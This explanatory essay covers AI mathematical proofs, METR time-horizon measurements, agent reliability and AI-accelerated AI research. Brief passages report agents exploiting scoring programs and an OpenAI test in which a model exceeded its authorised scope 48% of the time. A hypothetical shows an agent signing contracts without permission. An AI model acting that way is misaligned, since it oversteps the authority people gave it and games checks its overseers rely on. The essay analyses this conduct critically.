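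The proof suggests that far more follows from existing knowledge (its "deductive closure", as Abram Demski calls it) than most people assumed. In March, Tao said that solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. A system that only recombined existing ideas could still find such a connection. So even if critics are right that Claude recombined existing ideas, it no longer follows that Claude can't do what the best mathematicians do when they solve a famous problem.

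Benson-Tilsen's own standard, that models should form new concepts as a human scientist does, is harder to meet. The closest equivalent in mathematics is called theory building. Negative numbers are a simple example, because nobody could subtract three from two until someone had the concept. If readers of the shorter proof find a concept of this kind that came from Claude, it will seriously weaken his argument. If every idea in the proof turns out to derive from earlier human work, he can say that the proof is what he would expect from a very powerful machine for combining other people's ideas.

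### Why a perfect checker helps so much

Lean also makes discernment much less important. Suppose a model has only a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

With 5,000 attempts, this comes to more than 99%. The model doesn't have to know which attempt worked, because Lean rejects all the others.

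Without Lean, the model has to pick out the roughly five correct proofs among its 5,000 attempts itself. Suppose it recognises 90% of correct proofs and mistakenly approves 5% of wrong ones, which would be a respectable record for a human referee. It then approves four or five correct proofs and about 250 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of the proofs it approves are correct. For half of them to be correct, it could approve only about one in every 1,100 wrong proofs.

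The calculation simplifies real research, where attempts aren't independent and a good researcher has far better odds on each one. But it shows how a system could be excellent at mathematics and useless in a field where its ideas are just as likely to be right but go unchecked.

### Evidence about discernment

Most of the famous results provide little evidence of a model's discernment because people made the choices that required it. The division of labour is unusually clear in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a mathematics paper produced with Claude 5.5 models and Astra. AI agents found the constructions and proofs, wrote the Lean code and reviewed one another's work. The human author chose the questions and research directions and selected which results and proofs to keep. The agents might also have been able to select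 the results, but the paper provides no evidence that they can.

Mowshowitz describes a more direct but very informal test of judgement. Someone asked Claude how likely it was that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within 40 days. Claude put the chance at 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. It later identified several mistakes, including not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. A model that used this estimate to choose its own research would not have attempted the problem.

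People also predicted badly. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and Tao had recently speculated about 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. That looks much better than Claude's estimate, but it covered several problems. The exchange with Claude shows that a model can help with a proof without having a good sense of whether the proof is within reach, but one exchange can't show how well models judge research in general.

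Models seem better at finding errors in other people's work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate and been reading the draft for months, had called it credible and without major gaps. The draft was in ordinary mathematical writing, so proof-checking software could not verify it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

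The episode is impressive but hard to evaluate. Masullo had already said the draft had many imperfections, and Vakil didn't say in the note how serious the new ones were. It is also unclear how many false alarms the readers had to discard, which matters because a model could flag every real error simply by objecting to everything.

A model has a harder time finding errors in its own work, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again, as happened with the reasoning models in the Double-Checker study. A second model can help if it tends to miss different errors, which is presumably why Claude and Astra agents reviewed each other's work in the arithmetic progressions paper. But two models trained on much the same text might make the same mistake.

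Anthropic took this risk openly in November, when it published a Claude-written proof meant to show that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different. That result would settle an algebraic analogue of the question of whether P equals NP. Lean checked the proof, but according to VentureBeat the paper says that whether its formal statements match the mathematical claims "was judged only by AI readers". The answer to Buzzard's first question therefore depends entirely on the models' judgment in this case.

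Discernment also includes knowing what is worth telling others. Claude's write-up of the Riemann proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge refused to post it because he considered it unreadable slop. Tao has argued that mathematicians should focus less on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, including finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks that producing proofs may stop being the bottleneck in mathematics. If they are right, mathematicians' remaining work will depend heavily on judging which results matter and which explanation is best.

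### Beyond mathematics

VentureBeat's survey of November's results includes two from physics, where a proof can settle only part of the question.

| Result | What software has checked | What still needs judgement or experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | The whole proof | Whether its ideas are new, and what else they are good for |
| VP and VNP differ (Anthropic's proof) | The formal proof | Whether the formal statement means what the paper says |
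| Putting the Standard Model on a grid | Some of the mathematics | Whether the method works in practice |
| A quantum theory of gravity | Nothing so far | Whether the theory is right |

Physicists have struggled for decades to write the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, on a grid of points instead of in continuous space. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting OpenAI, supplied the strategy for tackling this problem, and Astra led the detailed proof work. Craig called the result an answer more in principle than in practice.

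The theory of gravity comes from Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, who worked with Astra over roughly 400 million tokens. In his preprint, he claims to reproduce an established formula for the entropy of black holes, along with other known results. Matching the formula is a meaningful test, because a theory that got it wrong would be hard to accept. But it is a far weaker test than verification in Lean, since other approaches to quantum gravity also reproduce the formula and they can't all be right. Physicists are still arguing about the preprint.

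Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better. Understanding AI suggested instead that this skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

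These views are less opposed than they sound, because nobody can test a wedding plan conclusively before the wedding. They conflict over fields where tests exist but are slow or expensive, such as drug development. If the drug-development agent could test only one new idea in each of its 20 rounds, and each idea had the same 0.1% chance of success, its chance of finding anything in a year would be about 2%. It couldn't use the mathematician's solution of trying 5,000 times, so it would have to start with much better ideas or choose well among them before sending any to the laboratory.

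Researchers could measure this kind of choice directly by asking a model and human experts to rank the same hundred proposed experiments, then checking which ranking better matched the results. The proposals would have to be recent enough that the model's training text contained none of the results. Some should come from the model itself, since people and models may both overrate their own ideas. If models beat the experts across several laboratory sciences, success in mathematics would be a much better guide to what language-model systems can do elsewhere.

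## How reliably language-model agents work on their own

An agent could choose the right molecule to test and still delay a drug programme by months if it ordered the wrong compound or misread a results file. To run the programme alone, it would have to do hundreds of ordinary tasks like these and get nearly all of them right.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, which evaluates AI agents, introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of how close agents are to working reliably on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

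### From human times to a curve

In January, METR (2026) released a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR sets the length at the geometric mean of their successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, the length would be two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4.

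Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

The last step is to fit a curve. METR assumes that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from four hours to eight. In a technical note from March, METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate. Rearranged, it says that the chance of completing a task of length t is

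P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and β at 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

### How fast the horizon is growing

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
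| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's January table. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered some recent values by 10–20%, according to a forum commenter called tdko. The figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 to 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

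METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January update gives the same result for the whole period but a much shorter doubling time for recent years. Growing from 12 hours in February 2026 to a working month, about 160 hours, would take about 3.7 doublings, so the forecast date depends heavily on which period the forecaster uses.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | When the horizon would reach 160 hours |
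|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. For the January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new horizon estimates were lower for old models and higher for recent ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

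The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Models therefore seem to have passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, and some of the rapid growth since then may overstate how much they improved.

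METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans may also be wrong. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in those times could matter. If METR's professionals were all faster or slower than typical ones, by about as much as they differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so Witkin's objection is a good reason to distrust the 12-hour figure but a weaker reason to distrust the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

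### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model can do and plenty that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.

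Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those and estimated the other 26. The curve also fits some models poorly on long tasks. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* pointed out that some models do better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, which the formula doesn't allow.

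The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 3.6 doublings, almost as many as the 3.7 between 12 hours and a working month. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Timothy B. Lee, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

The result is noisy but not meaningless. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but the model had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

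METR published new measurements on 20 November, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

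### From 50% to 80%

Nobody would leave an employee unsupervised if half of their work was wrong. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

A simple model of failure gives an idea of how much shorter it should be. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, whatever the task. If it completes half of the tasks of length h, it will complete a quarter of those of length 2h, and in general

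P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours.

The measured horizons are well below this. The GPT-5 figures that follow come from tdko and use METR's older tasks. The others come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and were taken from METR's data in October.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if failures came at a constant rate |
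|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 | 232 minutes |

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. Agents fail some short tasks every time, perhaps because they misunderstand a particular tool. If they failed at a constant rate over time, they would almost never fail a five-minute task.

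A small number of these tasks is enough to explain the gap. Suppose an agent always fails 12% of tasks, short and long alike, and has a constant rate of failure on the rest. Its chance of success is then 0.88 × 2^(−t/T), where T is the length at which it completes half of the tasks it can do at all. The ratio of its two horizons is

log₂(0.88/0.8) / log₂(0.88/0.5) ≈ 0.17

which matches Opus 4.5. Other mixtures of easy and hard tasks would fit equally well, so 12% is only an illustration.

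METR's own example supports this. GPT-5's horizon on the older tasks was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

How much retrying helps depends on how successes are spread across tasks. If every attempt at every task were a coin toss, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, however, three attempts would solve only 62.5% of all the tasks, and unlimited attempts would solve two thirds. Someone would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

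Recent progress can also look smaller when measured by the 80% horizon. Opus 4.6 had twice GPT-5.2's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer. A company that wanted dependable work would have noticed little difference between them on tasks like METR's. This mismatch between the two measures may have been temporary. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and the writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

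METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. For Opus 4.6, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives about ten minutes. Neither figure is a measurement, and METR has too few tasks to tell which is closer to the truth.

### When half right is good enough

An agent that succeeds half the time can still save a lot of work if someone checks its output. Suppose a task would take an engineer two hours, checking the agent's attempt takes her 20 minutes, and she does the task herself if the attempt is wrong. She spends an average of 80 minutes per task if the agent succeeds half the time, and 44 minutes if it succeeds 80% of the time.

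When an agent works on its own, its errors accumulate. If a project has ten tasks that each depend on the one before, an agent that succeeds at each task 80% of the time will finish the whole project about 11% of the time. At 50% per task, it will finish about one project in a thousand. To finish 90% of projects, it would need to succeed at each task about 99% of the time.

The best agent in the Continual Learning Exam did worse than we would expect from this kind of accumulation alone. It completed all five assignments in 23% of jobs, but would have done so in 47% if the later assignments in each job had been as easy for it as the first.

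Repairing mistakes along the way, as Seth Herd suggests, would help with occasional slips but much less with tasks that the agent fails every time, because it might never produce a correct version to replace the wrong one. For those tasks, the agent would have to realise that it needed help.

### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

The tasks researchers give agents in their everyday work are a harder test than METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

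Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At that level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in about seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Growth was rapid on real work too, so Witkin's claim that we can learn "almost nothing" from METR's benchmark about whether AI will transform work looks too strong.

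But agents are far less reliable than one would expect from their results on METR's tasks. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on those tasks in February, while OpenAI's agents in October still failed more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. People chose the tasks and often had to supervise the agents closely. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

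In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the company data to estimate 80% horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

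Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. The people it pays to do them have never seen the project, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Naam cites an estimate that someone who works on the same code every day might finish up to ten times faster. A job that METR counts as two hours could then take an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about three times at OpenAI and four times at Google.

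The remaining gap may not be METR's error. METR's tasks can no longer measure the newest models, so Naam compares the company data with horizons that other people extrapolated from a general index of AI ability. That extrapolation could be wrong even if METR measured earlier models correctly. Researchers may also give agents a different mix of tasks as the agents improve. Naam's evidence is still a strong reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an experienced employee's work.

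### What the tests leave out

Suppose a charity asks an agent to replace its donor database over four months. The director says she wants something "easier to use". The fundraisers take this to mean fewer screens, while the accountant wants to keep every report in the old system. The agent has to find out what each of them needs and settle the conflict, and those needs may change once they try the new system.

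METR's tasks contain very little of this, because a program has to be able to score the result. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Timothy Lee adds that people in a workplace may not agree on whether a job was done well.

Some of METR's November tests required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two kinds of task, but they support the suspicion that success in programming doesn't fully carry over to work without a clear right answer.

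The charity's agent also has to deal with other people. The software supplier misses a deadline, and one volunteer keeps her own spreadsheet of donors and doesn't want to give it up. In a passage Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that none of its tasks involve working or competing with anyone else, that few require careful use of a limited resource, and that very few punish mistakes. An agent that writes faulty code in a METR test can usually fix it and run it again, but the charity can't take back an email sent to 40,000 donors.

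Herd argues that agents can repair their errors, but this holds only for errors that can be undone. An agent that corrects nearly all of its mistakes might do very well on METR's task suite and still be a poor choice to run a mailing list, because it can't take back an email once it has been sent.

The length of the project matters in itself. A long task, in METR's sense, has parts that depend on each other. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. If the agent decides in the second week to store married couples as one donor, this may cause trouble with tax receipts in the fourteenth week, and the agent will need to remember why it chose to do so.

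Tests made up of month-long tasks are very expensive to build. Timing three people on each of 30 such tasks would take 90 months of skilled work. METR will therefore probably keep relying on estimates of how long people take to do the longest tasks, which are the most relevant to autonomous competence.

The only evidence on how well agents work on their own for months comes from individual trials, such as Ethan Mollick's newsletter business, which never reached its first customer. A single trial like this can't establish a success rate.

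### Staying within the task's authority

The charity's director lets the agent collect quotes and copy records, but only she may sign contracts. She is away when the supplier's discount is about to expire. If the agent signs in her name, the database will be cheaper and ready on time, but the director will have good reason never to use the agent again.

Keeping to the limits of a task is part of doing it competently, because an agent that might do something nobody permitted is much harder for an employer to plan around than one that sometimes fails to finish. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope on several occasions in 2026.

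Most tests of ability aren't designed to measure whether an agent stops when it should. A test that scores only finished work gives an agent that stops to ask for permission the same mark as one that fails. Developers who train models on such scores may reward agents for getting around obstacles that should have stopped them. METR's reviewers catch one form of this problem when they look for runs that exploited the scoring program.

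OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its intended scope to complete a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

This large improvement suggests that a more capable model doesn't have to be worse at respecting limits. But OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, and one kind of test can't cover every limit an employer might set. A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model stayed within its limits in all of 100 independent runs, its true rate of overstepping could still be about 3%. At that rate, an agent that ran into one such obstacle every working day would overstep two or three times during the charity's four-month project.

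## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies use their agents to help build the next generation of agents. The *Technical primer*, published on 30 November by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a possible feedback loop in which agents speed up AI research, so better agents arrive sooner and speed it up further. Vladimir Nesov's argument that dependable but uninventive agents could lead to full AGI depends on this loop being strong.

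In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists some small early examples of AI improving AI, such as programs that found a better training algorithm in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, though neither caused an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology contributes something to its own improvement, so the strength of the feedback loop matters more than its existence.

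### Code, experiments and choices

Suppose a researcher wants to make training cheaper by changing the order in which a model reads its training text. She spends four days writing code, four days waiting for experiments to run, and two days deciding what to test and what the results mean. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 days instead of ten, so she works about 1.6 times as fast. If the agent wrote the code instantly, the project would still take six days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get.

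Choosing better ideas could help her more. If one in five of her ideas works, she needs 50 days on average for each success. An assistant that helped her choose ideas so that half of them worked would reduce this to 20 days, even if each project took just as long.

The evidence of acceleration is strongest for coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict.

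OpenAI says its researchers are also running more experiments, with the number per active experimenter reaching a record in August 2026. The company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the increase isn't due to agents alone. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one in May.

There is much less evidence that AI improves the choice of research direction. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the company's priorities and judged which results to pursue. Anthropic has compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for 2025 models. That is progress, but finding a good next step within a project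 is easier than finding a project worth starting.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to a whole research project. They gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the researchers rejected both results.

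Two papers are a very small sample, and an author may judge an answer harshly if it is very different from her own. Companies have also released better models since July. The test is still more informative than most, because the agents couldn't have learned the answers from their training text and had no automated feedback on whether they were getting close.

### A model of the loop

A simple model shows how strong the loop has to be. Software efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times it doubles when the total research done so far on AI software doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient.

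Now suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as efficient provides twice as much research effort. The time between doublings then follows in three steps:

1. To double efficiency once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the AI does research twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

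If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so progress keeps speeding up. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows even though the AI researchers keep improving. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.8 months | 12 months | 39 months |
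| Total for five doublings | 3.3 years | 5 years | 9.9 years |

With r at 1.5, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in just under five years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point. The model is useful for judging whether progress would speed up at first, but not how far it would go.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure r directly, but if software efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives an estimate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each has roughly tripled every year, which makes r about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down.

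That estimate is very uncertain. Researchers disagree about how fast software has improved, and their estimates depend partly on which stages of training they include. The table uses the range of published growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and keeps the assumption that effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
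| Pretraining, for the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole training process, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| The whole training process, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The figure for effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If effort had doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be about 1.6. AI companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running agents, so outsiders can't properly calculate total effort.

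Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from earlier evidence that, once AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. The numbers don't support a much stronger claim. Research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed increasing effort to keep progress steady, which is a reason to expect r to fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

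### Whether chips are the real limit

In the model, more AI researchers always means more research. But they also need computing power to test their ideas, and a company can't get more chips just by adding AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. If experiments are the limit, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run them.

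How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Let L be the amount of research labour and E the amount of experimental computing, both set to 1 today. Economists often combine two such inputs with a formula like this:

research speed = ((L^ρ + E^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows what happens if labour increases while computing power stays the same.

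| How well labour can replace experiments | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ρ → −∞) | No faster | No faster |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| Moderately (ρ → 0) | 3.2 times as fast | No limit |
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 5.5 times as fast | No limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

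Events at OpenAI in August suggest that chips are scarce there. New security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, and within a week the computing power used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other experiments onto the freed chips, making up about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove the others.

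People who expect fast acceleration reasonably reply that researchers waste a lot of computing power. A better researcher can catch a bug before a run starts, stop a hopeless run after an hour, or answer a question with a small model instead of a large one. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers halve the computing power needed for training, the same chips can run twice as many tests of the same kind.

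That last point fails if the experiments have to grow along with the models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements to AI software help much more at large scale. Someone testing such an improvement on a small model might see almost no benefit and discard it. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether bigger models require bigger experiments. They suggest that AI companies could easily learn more by asking their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

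### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The r model assumes that software twice as good does twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a quantity companies can measure, the rise in research productivity when AI gets better. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

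They call acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI progress would keep getting faster even with no growth in staff or computing power. In their model this happens if

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software progress) > 1

They put r at 1 and the last term at 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

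Anthropic engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude in spring 2026, when Anthropic's models were about 16 points above their early 2025 level. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. In the r model, it means that doubling software efficiency raised research effort by only about half. If nothing else grew, each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of 0.7.

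Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the conclusion depends heavily on r. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, r is about 2.1, and the loop is above the threshold on the same survey's figures. It would stay above even if the true productivity gain were only 3.3-fold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising.

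*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model and concludes that the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up, and that progress can be fast even if the loop is not self-amplifying. Both possibilities make a self-amplifying loop harder to recognise. Improvements that companies share could also make the whole industry self-amplifying even if no single company is.

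### What the companies claimed

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, based on work done in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude probably took over the easiest work first. Benjamin Todd extrapolates that Claude will be close to doing all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, but this assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate.

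OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set itself the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". By those metrics, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that needs much less direction.

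Also in September, more than 20 researchers published a paper together, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to the magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. The agreement of senior people at rival companies on the same warning is notable, but the signers' fame doesn't make the extrapolations more reliable.

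Ramez Naam (2026) argued the opposite in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, asking why we can't see it if AI is improving itself so effectively. He interpreted OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as showing no improvement. The company's later figures weaken that point, since success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. But his question was a good one in September, because almost all of the evidence for acceleration came from companies measuring themselves.

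### METR's investigation at Anthropic

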